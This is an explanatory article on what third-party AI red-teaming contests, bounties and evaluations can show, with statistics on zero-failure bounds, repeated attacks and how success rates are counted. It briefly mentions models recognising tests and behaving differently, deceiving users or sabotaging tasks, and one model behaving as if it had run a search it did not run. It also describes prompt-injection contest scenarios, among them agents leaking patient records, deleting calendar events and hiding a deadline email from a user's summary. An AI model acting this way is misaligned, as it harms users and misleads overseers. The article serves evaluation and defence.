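# Third-party tests and prize competitions as evidence of AI safety and privacy

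## Tests, testers and the claims their results are used for

In third-party testing of artificial intelligence, people who neither built nor sell an AI system examine it. The testers may be contestants after prize money, academics, specialist firms or government institutes. They mostly test large language models, which are programs that write text and code. Once a company connects these models to tools, they act as agents that browse the web, read email and run commands. Companies cite the results in advertising and in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish alongside a new model.

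Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, announces that its assistant, which reads customers' email and files, "won an independent red-teaming contest, so it is safe". Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, as an attacker or a careless user might. In many such contests the winners are the attackers, so "won" may not mean that the assistant withstood attacks. Holistic AI (2025), for instance, advertised a $50,000 award from a red-teaming hackathon held by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The firm earned it for research on how to attack agents, which reflects well on its testers but is no evidence about the safety of its products.

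Suppose Larkspur means that attackers broke its assistant less often than any other in the contest. For "so it is safe" to follow, at least these things must hold:

1. The assistant that the attackers faced is the one that customers use.
2. The attacks covered the harms that matter to those customers.
3. The attackers were able, and had reason to try hard.
4. Whoever decided which attacks had succeeded decided correctly.
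5. Larkspur has reported all its results, including the bad ones.
6. Nothing relevant has changed since the contest.

### How the inference breaks

A test result can fail to support the claim it is used for even when nobody lies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A universal jailbreak is an input pattern that works across many requests to get past a model's safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and trained refusals meant to stop it from doing harm. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked. AISI's result therefore describes a system that OpenAI has since changed. Developers also use results for one product as evidence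 about another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card treats most safety results for the ordinary model as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computation behind each answer. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter. That may well be sensible, but it is the company's own judgement rather than a tester's finding.

The types of request a test covers can affect its result more than the choice of model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that jailbreaking the same model takes about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The speaker attributes the difference to companies having invested in defending against a narrow set of misuse requests. A contest limited to biology would have made that model look much harder to jailbreak than it is for other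 harmful requests.

Attackers differ as much as harms do. Many published test sets consist of fixed prompts, while a serious opponent mounts an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to beat. The speaker in *Current State of AI Agent Security* warns that good scores on fixed tests give "a false sense of security". The talk promotes the contests of Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security, so the speaker has an interest in making this point. But people without that interest draw a similar lesson from penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its own network. An easy break-in shows that the defences are weak, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed attempt doesn't show they are strong, because testers who imitate a state's hackers may fail where the real ones would succeed.

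Results also depend on the judge, the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example with two equally vulnerable systems. Half of all attacks on each really succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. For system A, it recognises 76% of the real successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so A's expected score is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 46%. For system B, the judge's rates are 90% and 30%, so the expected score is 60%. A would appear safer only because of the judge's errors. They also cite a study of real models in which automated judges often mistook one of the safe ways Claude 2.1 answered for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models.

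Larkspur could have entered five contests and advertised only the best result. A company that gives testers early access to a model may also control what they publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces contract terms that require outside testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says the purpose is to protect confidential information and factual accuracy. There can be good reasons for redaction, the removal of material from a report before it is published, but outsiders can't tell whether a detail was withheld for security or because it was embarrassing. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government proposes that evaluators disclose as much as they can by default.

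Brundage and colleagues think a test's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts its model or the software around it. The model can also change during a test, because some providers switch to a weaker or compressed version without notice when they are overloaded.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate of harm a tester observes depends on five things: the model, the procedure for drawing out harm, the scoring rule, the sampling method, and the threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even though the model stays the same. Kaur holds that a result carries over to real use only if there are enough trials to tell signal from noise, the test inputs resemble what the system will meet in use, and the system's robustness extends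 beyond the particular prompts in the test. Larkspur could meet the first two requirements and still fail the third if it had trained its assistant to refuse the tricks most often used in the contest.

### Four claims that pass for "safe"

Even with all of that in order, Larkspur has shown only that its assistant did better than its rivals, which can mean little. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a Gray Swan contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The models differed sharply in how often they were broken, so the data support a ranking, but participants broke every model at least once, including the one ranked first.

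To show that system A resists attack better than system B, testers must check both for the same harms, with the same effort and a judge whose errors do not favour either system. They must also calculate the scores in the same way. The usual score is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, which depends on what testers count as a success and as an attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with reported rates of 89% and 31%. The higher rate came from sampling 392 responses to each harmful request and scoring the most promising one, while the lower rate came from sampling a single response. A request that works one time in a hundred has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the extra attempts may account for much of the gap.

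A different claim is that a safeguard holds against a stated attacker with a stated budget. To test this, the tester has to mount the strongest attack possible within that budget, and doesn't need to treat rivals equally. The result is naturally expressed as a price or a number of hours. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks safeguards this way, by what it would cost to make a model reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found the cost "alarmingly low" for two of the four models tested.

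A developer may claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, for example that it could not help a novice make a pathogen. Testers should usually remove the safeguards to test this claim, because a refusal shows that the safeguards worked but not what the model can do. OpenAI has therefore let outside testers in biology and cybersecurity use versions of its models both with and without safeguards. The test also requires elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do through tools, prompts and computing budget. Results depend heavily on the harness, which is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and retries. A model that fails with a poor harness may succeed with a better one. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, also separates capability from safeguards, describing them as two stages of risk assessment.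 OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds comparison between systems as a third kind of claim.

The most ambitious claim is that a system has no flaw of a given kind, for example that nobody can recover private records from it. Companies often in effect claim this when they advertise privacy. One reproduced failure refutes the claim, and red teaming is good at finding such failures. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof". Failed attacks are weaker evidence for the claim than a reproduced failure is against it. How much they count depends on detection power, the probability that a test finds a flaw of a given kind if the flaw is there, and Kaur shows that this probability can be very small for rare harms. A mathematical proof about the design could support the claim within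 the proof's assumptions. InstaHide, a scheme for disguising training images, showed that expert admiration cannot support it. The scheme won a Bell Labs prize in 2020, but attackers could undo the disguise.

Because the claims need such different set-ups, testers have to choose among them before they start. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, asks evaluators to specify in advance what they are evaluating for. It also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators settle their methods and draft the report before they interact with the model. Problems often cannot be fixed afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the data that earlier researchers had logged were not detailed enough to reanalyse.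 *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 NIST notice, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Who runs the tests, and who pays

Eight kinds of test supply most of the results that companies cite. The arrangements vary, so the table gives the usual case.

| Kind of test | What happens | Who usually pays | What the testers see |
|---|---|---|---|
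| Open contest | Anyone may attack a set of systems for prize money. | The contest platform, AI companies, sometimes a government | Working systems, often with their names hidden |
| Bounty | A company rewards outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report. | The company | The live product or a test version |
| Defence contest | Attackers try to beat one particular defence. | The defence's developer or a research sponsor | The defence, sometimes in full detail |
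| Prize awarded by a panel | Experts compare entries and choose a winner. | A company, foundation or government | Mostly papers and demonstrations; the panel may attack nothing |
| Graded benchmark | An outside body scores systems or companies on a fixed scale. | Donors and research funders | Public versions and published documents |
| Commissioned evaluation | A company invites specialists to test a model, often before release. | The company, in money or free use of its models | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards |
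| Government evaluation | A public institute tests a model. | Taxpayers | Released models, or early ones by agreement with the developer |
| Review of a company's own case | Outsiders check the company's argument that its risks are low. | The company or the reviewers' donors | Internal documents, including some that the public never gets |

Gray Swan (2025) reports that in a month-long open challenge run with AISI, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymous models and succeeded about 62,000 times, for $171,800 in prizes. Developers of such models often help fund the attacks. For example, Gray Swan's *Latest News* for October 2026 announces a $300,000 challenge funded by the company and "leading AI labs". Government testing has other limits. In the US, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, formerly CAISI, relies on voluntary agreements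 with developers and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

Reviewing a company's own case differs from testing its systems. Buck, a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes assessors who generate facts, as a penetration tester does, from those who analyse existing evidence, much of it the company's own. He thinks the two jobs call for different skills and finds it odd that the literature on AI auditing so often treats them as one. The non-profit METR does both. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests of models, some in partnership with the developers, separately from its reviews of developers' risk assessments.

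Outside testers are not necessarily independent. *FLARE-AI* (2026) reserves "third party" for independent evaluators and calls contracted ones second parties. OpenAI follows the more common usage, which includes testers it pays. It offers payment to all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and no payment depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but Brundage and colleagues worry about another. They observe that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, so a tester who wants access to the next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls charity, the obvious alternative, "unpredictable and insufficient" and proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund.

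None of this makes self-assessment preferable. A company's staff know the system best, but *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, warns that they may be more forgiving than outsiders. Most outside evaluators, however, get only the public access any user has, according to Brundage and colleagues. With this "black-box" access, they send inputs and study the outputs. Companies seldom grant "gray-box" access, which adds a partial view of the workings, such as the model's written reasoning, or "white-box" access, which adds the model's internal parameters.

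### What the tests look for

Larkspur's customers would also need to know which failures the contestants were looking for. The most familiar category is harmful content, such as instructions for a phishing site. Tests for it are easy to design badly. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one well-known set of "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it doesn't violate the usage policies in question. Tests of dangerous capability check whether a model could give serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack, even if it refuses by default.

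For an assistant that reads email, hijacking may be the larger worry. Attackers do this through prompt injection, text that makes a model follow their instructions. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in a page, email or file that the model reads, so the victim types nothing unusual. Hijacking can cause data leaks, and so can extracting what a model has memorised. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini spoke of attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data. At the same workshop, Ilona Cohen of the bounty company HackerOne used "AI security" for protecting AI systems from the outside world and "AI safety" for protecting the outside world from AI. A contest that tests one is poor evidence about the other, and a company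 that advertises a product as "safe and private" is usually claiming both.

Bias seldom appears in a single answer, so testers have to compare many answers about different groups of people, and they may disagree about what counts as a failure. Other harms are hard to test in a short contest because they can build up over long use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover two of these, emotional dependence on AI systems and AI-induced psychosis.

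Misaligned behaviour is conduct that neither the developer nor the user intended, such as deceiving the user or sabotaging a task. Tests for it need to show what a model tends to do when nobody is attacking it, but a model may recognise a test and behave differently, a problem testers call evaluation awareness. Some models mention in their written reasoning that they suspect a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, and regards measuring such unspoken awareness as an open research problem.

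## What follows from a test that finds no failure

Suppose nobody had managed to hijack Larkspur's assistant during its contest, a better result than any real contest has produced. The company would want to know how low the true failure rate must be. The standard answer depends on assumptions that red teaming often violates.

### The 3/n bound

Surgeons faced this problem before AI companies did. During the boom in keyhole surgery, some claimed series of operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that even if none of n patients has a complication, the true complication rate could be as high as about 3/n.

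The derivation of the bound assumes that every trial fails independently with the same probability p, so the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, because any higher p would make it smaller still. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The approximation is good once n is above 30.

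Even after 3,000 trials with no failures, the failure rate could be as high as 0.1%. If customers used the assistant a million times a day, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. Larkspur would need three million trials with no failures to lower that limit to one failure a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the trials alone can't show that.

If the judge misses some failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is higher. For example, if the judge overlooks one real failure in five, 3,000 apparently clean trials limit the rate of failures the judge would notice to 0.1%, and the rate of all failures to 0.1% / 0.8, or 0.125%. Error bars calculated with the bootstrap, which many researchers use, can also mislead. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed results, so if no attack succeeded, every resample also contains no successes and the error bar runs from zero to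 zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, points this out for a result whose exact upper bound was 3.6%.

### Attackers who try again

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gray Swan contest on hijacking agents, in which 0.5% of attempts against the most robust model succeeded. At that rate, 200 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

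That calculation assumes every harmful request is equally likely to get through. If one in ten requests each got through 5% of the time and the rest never did, the average success rate would still be 0.5%, but an attacker who tried every request 200 times would get only about 10% of them through.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore replace the single p with a spread of probabilities, which they model with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. After fitting it to 100 attempts per request, they predict what share of requests would get through with 1,000 attempts. Their predictions missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that which of two attack methods works better can depend on the number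 of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on a single attempt but better by the fifteenth.

*Depth, Not Breadth* found that some requests got through on nearly every draw while many never did in 100, and a single beta curve can't represent both groups. The extrapolation depends on the fit, so testers should check the fit on their own data before quoting a figure for 1,000 attempts.

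An attacker can get a harmful answer by repeating a request without changing a word. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when each was asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times.

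Some of that rise could come from the automated judge. By the same formula, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would wrongly flag at least one answer to 63% of requests. The judge can't have been that unreliable on every model, since Olmo-3-7B ended at 17.9%. But judging errors can inflate the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment that also repeated unchanged requests. The apparent success rate was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model assessed the answers, and about 42% on an informal manual review.

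### Many attempts by the same people

If a contestant has failed 300 times with one trick, trying it again with a comma changed adds little independent evidence. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r. Here, m is the number of attempts per person, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts by the same person. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

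In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made 271,588 attempts, or about 585 each. If r is 0.05, a weak correlation chosen only for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 584 × 0.05, or about 30, and the attempts are equivalent to about 9,000 independent ones. If a contest of this size had found no failure, the uncorrected bound would be about 0.001% and the corrected bound about 0.033%, thirty times higher.

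Doubling the number of contestants would have doubled the effective number of attempts, but doubling each contestant's attempts would have raised it by less than 2%. Even 9,000 is probably too high for this value of r, because the formula assumes that everyone contributes equally, and Dziemian and colleagues say that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

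The 3/n bound also requires the trials to be a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. Larkspur could come close to this for ordinary customers by sampling their real requests. Attackers, however, search for an input that works, and they can reuse or sell it once they find it. Suppose one phrase in a trillion defeats the assistant. Random testing will almost certainly miss it, and the resulting bound will be correct for random phrases, but an attacker who learns the phrase will succeed every time.

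A dangerous input can look ordinary. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of their harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick anyone. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer the original wording harmfully about once in eight million tries and the most effective paraphrase 28% of the time. Picking the most effective of 25 paraphrases exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording, but an attacker would pick the same way.

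Collecting more random trials doesn't solve this problem. Testers can instead search as an attacker would and report how hard they searched, but the 3/n formula no longer applies directly, because each attempt depends on what the searcher learned from the last one. One way to make it apply is to count each attacker as a single trial. If 60 attackers, chosen at random from some population, each spend a week and all fail, the formula gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share of that population that would succeed in a week. This bound is much weaker than one based on thousands of prompts, but it describes the threat Larkspur is worried about.

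### What a pass adds to earlier beliefs

How much a clean result should reassure someone depends on what they believed beforehand and how likely the test was to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that Larkspur's assistant has no flaw of the kind tested, and that the test would find such a flaw 60% of the time. Both numbers are invented. The assistant can pass because it has no flaw (probability 0.30) or because the test misses one (0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28). After a pass, the observer should therefore think there is a 0.30 / 0.58, or about 52%, chance that the assistant has no such flaw.

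With 95% power, the same pass would raise the probability from 30% to about 90%. With 5% power, which is quite possible for a rare harm, it would raise it only to 31%. Passing a second test with 60% power would raise the probability from 52% to 73% if the second test's blind spots were unrelated to those of the first. If both teams try the same published tricks, the second pass raises the probability very little.

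The observer can also start from a belief about the failure rate, and that belief matters most when the data contain no failures. One standard way to represent ignorance is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the data, which gives an estimated failure rate of 0.033% after 3,000 clean trials. Another is to add half of each, which gives 0.017%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral starting beliefs can give conflicting estimates in this way, and recommends using any available background knowledge. For Larkspur, that might be the failure rates of similar assistants, most of which attackers have broken.

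### Estimating the flaws that testers missed

When two teams find flaws in the same system, the overlap between their lists can indicate how many flaws remain. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark one catch, release it and count the marked fish in the next. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in Larkspur's assistant, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all flaws, there are about 100 in total. The teams found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain.

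This works only if the teams search independently, every flaw is equally easy to find, and testers can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. In practice, some flaws are much easier to find than others, and both teams tend to find the easy ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. With 20 shared flaws instead of 12, the formula would give a total of 60, with only 10 still unfound. Teams with different specialities find too few of the same flaws, which makes the estimate too high.

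The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next successful attack will be of a kind nobody has yet seen. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of successful attacks. If a contest records 500 successful attacks and 25 kinds occur only once, the estimate is 5%. This assumes that successes are independent draws from a fixed mix of kinds. When contestants copy a successful attack, a rare kind becomes common and the estimate falls, while prizes for originality raise it. The estimate also depends on how finely the organisers divide attacks into kinds. It doesn't account for severity, so the unseen 5% of attacks could do most of the harm.

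Neither method works when testers have found nothing, since capture-recapture then divides zero by zero. Both are more useful when a company fixes every flaw the testers listed and announces that its product has "no known vulnerabilities".

### Limits known from flight software

Engineers who certify aircraft worked through much of this decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, testing the system until it failed once would take about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would still take 114 years.

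Repairing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve this problem. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. They identified an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. A system with one input a month and a test time of a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing. A popular chatbot is the opposite case, because the public can send it more requests in a day than testers can check in months.

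Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar conclusion. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for T hours without failing has a probability of T / (T + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, it therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. To expect a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test, an observer must more or less have expected that before the test began.

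Similar reasoning applies to a developer's track record. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, an observer with no other knowledge should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). After five trouble-free products, that probability is about 86%, which is encouraging but far below what a safety-critical system needs.

They also count failure-free time only from the last repair, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Under that rule, the count for GPT-5.5 would have restarted each time OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's test.

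### Forecasting rare behaviour

Nobody can run enough tests to see the rarest failures, so some researchers try to predict them from smaller samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, begins with the "elicitation probability", the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measured even if the behaviour never appears in the test, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer.

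One forecasting method converts each query's elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a roughly straight line as the score rises. Researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set.

Forecasts of misuse risk over 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of settings, forecasts for the single riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, while those from a simpler statistical model were too low in 72%. Even a coarse forecast, accurate only to within a factor of ten, can distinguish a failure expected once a decade from one expected every week.

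Most of these forecasts estimated the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, though it could give the same help in many other words. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers, and its forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the riskiest query would succeed more often than not. The experiments never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They also used attackers who didn't adapt and drew the test queries from the same source as the later ones. A determined attacker would adapt and try different kinds of queries, so the good results apply mainly to cases where a model receives more requests of a familiar kind.

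*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such forecasts from direct estimates of a small probability. Angell and colleagues make direct estimates with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, collect its answers, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average weight estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, for which ordinary sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many. The method requires white-box access.

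Forecasts are more convincing when someone later checks them against real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check at OpenAI. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in live traffic. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

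The forecasts are less impressive than they sound, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where forecasts are most needed. The worst forecast was 21 times too low, for the rate at which a model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

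In the same study, an audit of about 700,000 samples of GPT-5.4's live traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that any new kind must occur in less than 0.00286% of cases. Their bound is nearly seven times the plain 3/n bound because they assume that the audit is certain to notice a new kind only after ten occurrences, and they allow for up to ten new kinds. At a million replies a day, their bound still permits about 29 cases of a new kind of misbehaviour daily.

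A simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes this criticism of simulation and instead searches directly for rare, severe cases, such as prompts that make a model consume excessive computing resources.

Outsiders can run a less accurate version of OpenAI's simulation without the company's private data. When Williams and colleagues used public chat logs from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent traffic, their average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An independent tester could therefore roughly estimate ordinary misbehaviour, at least for chatbots whose users resemble those in the logs.

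### What a limited bound is good for

A company could fairly object that these standards are too high, since few products need the reliability of an aircraft. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* accepts that testing can't establish the failure rates required in avionics, but points out that it can show a rate is below some bound. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software while acknowledging that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

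Even a modest bound can guide design. Suppose testing has shown that an attacker's email hijacks Larkspur's assistant at most 0.1% of the time. An attacker who can send 200 independent emails then has up to an 18% chance of success. If Larkspur can recognise failed attempts and blocks the sender after ten, that maximum falls to about 1%. The lower figure doesn't hold if attackers can easily change addresses, so Larkspur would need to test whether they can.

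A bound may also overstate real-world risk. Dziemian and colleagues showed contestants the whole conversation and told them exactly which action to trigger, information real attackers would seldom have. They therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. This is reasonable for attackers like the contestants, but someone more skilled, or able to attack over several turns, could succeed more often.

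Larkspur could defend a claim such as "In 3,000 independent attempts, attackers with this access and this much time never hijacked the assistant, so we are 95% confident that such attackers succeed less than once in a thousand attempts." A customer could compare those attackers with the ones it expects to face, which it couldn't do if Larkspur only called the assistant "safe".

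## Public contests to break AI systems

Gray Swan has published detailed papers on two of its contests. The papers show how a public contest turns thousands of people's attempts into a score, and how much that score depends on the organisers' choices.

### A month of attacks on agents

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its 44 scenarios. Contestants won a scenario by getting an AI agent to break its rules. In one, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the contestant had to make it reveal another patient's data. In another, the agent managed a calendar, and the contestant had to get it to delete all the user's events for the year. The scenarios covered four kinds of violation: leaking confidential information, pursuing goals that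 conflict with the agent's rules, producing prohibited content and taking prohibited actions.

In some scenarios contestants talked to the agent directly, and in others they could only plant text in something the agent would read, such as a résumé or an event listing. The organisers simulated the agents' tools. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers, including several that had not yet been released, and contestants didn't know which model each agent used.

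Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800. Some prizes rewarded the total number of successful attacks, or "breaks", while others rewarded speed or being the first to break a model. A contestant who is paid by the break does best by reusing a trick that already works on a weak model, but one who wants a first-break prize has to work on a model that nobody has broken yet.

Automated judges checked each submission first. Some scenarios used a short program that checked, for example, whether the agent had altered a record belonging to someone other than the current user. Others used a majority vote of three language models that read the conversation, and some used both methods. Contestants could appeal a rejection to a stronger model a limited number of times a day, and after that to a person at AISI. Nobody had a reason to appeal a success granted by mistake, so appeals could only raise the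 success rate.

Contestants succeeded about 62,000 times and broke every model on every behaviour they were asked to elicit. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models of similar ability, differed substantially in robustness. Reasoning for longer before answering made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but hardly helped o3-mini.

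Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours when tested with one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all behaviours when tested with ten. An attacker who can reuse other people's successful attacks therefore needs far fewer tries than the contestants did.

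### Hijacks that the user doesn't see

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Gray Swan's next contest on this subject to produce a paper, attackers had the harder task of making an agent do something harmful while keeping its final reply from revealing the attack. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because users tend to read only the final reply. In their example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker uses a marketing email to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks ordinary, so the user misses the deadline.

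In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping or home automation. In 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. Each scenario started partway through a conversation the organisers had prepared. The attacker controlled one fixed piece of text, such as the body of an email. The agent then had a single turn to act, during which it could use several tools.

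The contest lasted three weeks, and its prizes totalled $40,000. Contestants could revise their text as often as they liked after watching how the agent responded, and they submitted a result for judging when the attack seemed to work. Each contestant saw the 13 models under a different set of random names, and the model selected by default was also effectively random. This kept a model from attracting extra attacks because of its fame or its place on the list. The organisers left the four trial scenarios out of the final results for each model.

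Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of all attempts on that model, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The organisers could have calculated the score in several other ways.

### What to divide by

The table gives results from the 2026 paper under different counting rules.

| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per chat, all models | 8,648 / 271,588 | 3.2% |
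| Successes per judged submission, all models | 8,648 / 67,634 | 12.8% |
| Scenarios broken at least once, Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 / 37 | 35% |
| Scenarios broken at least once, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 / 37 | 100% |

A chat is one try against a model, and a submission is a try that the contestant asked to have judged. The rate per chat includes experiments that contestants never expected to work. Contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, so the rate per submission leaves out most obvious failures and partly measures how well contestants could recognise their own successes.

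An attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the agent and send only what worked. The relevant figure is then how often a successful attack works again on the same model, which neither rate measures. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks, those on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. A model with a 0.5% score may therefore offer little protection against an attack that has already worked on it.

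The 2025 contest produced a similar spread of figures. Dividing its 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%. The speaker in *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes the results as one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. Zou and colleagues report an overall success rate of 12.7% because they divide by user sessions, which can each contain several attempts. If they pooled all sessions to calculate this rate, there were about 490,000 sessions, averaging nearly four attempts each. The similarity between this 12.7% per session and the later contest's 12.8% per submission is a coincidence.

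Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the website where the company now publishes its results, uses another definition. One set of figures there counts each message from a contestant as an attempt and reports 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million messages, or 2.8%. An attacker who breaks a model on the tenth message has a success rate of 10%, but would have a rate of 100% if each conversation counted as one attempt. Counting messages makes models look harder to break when attacks take several turns, even if those attacks nearly always work in the end.

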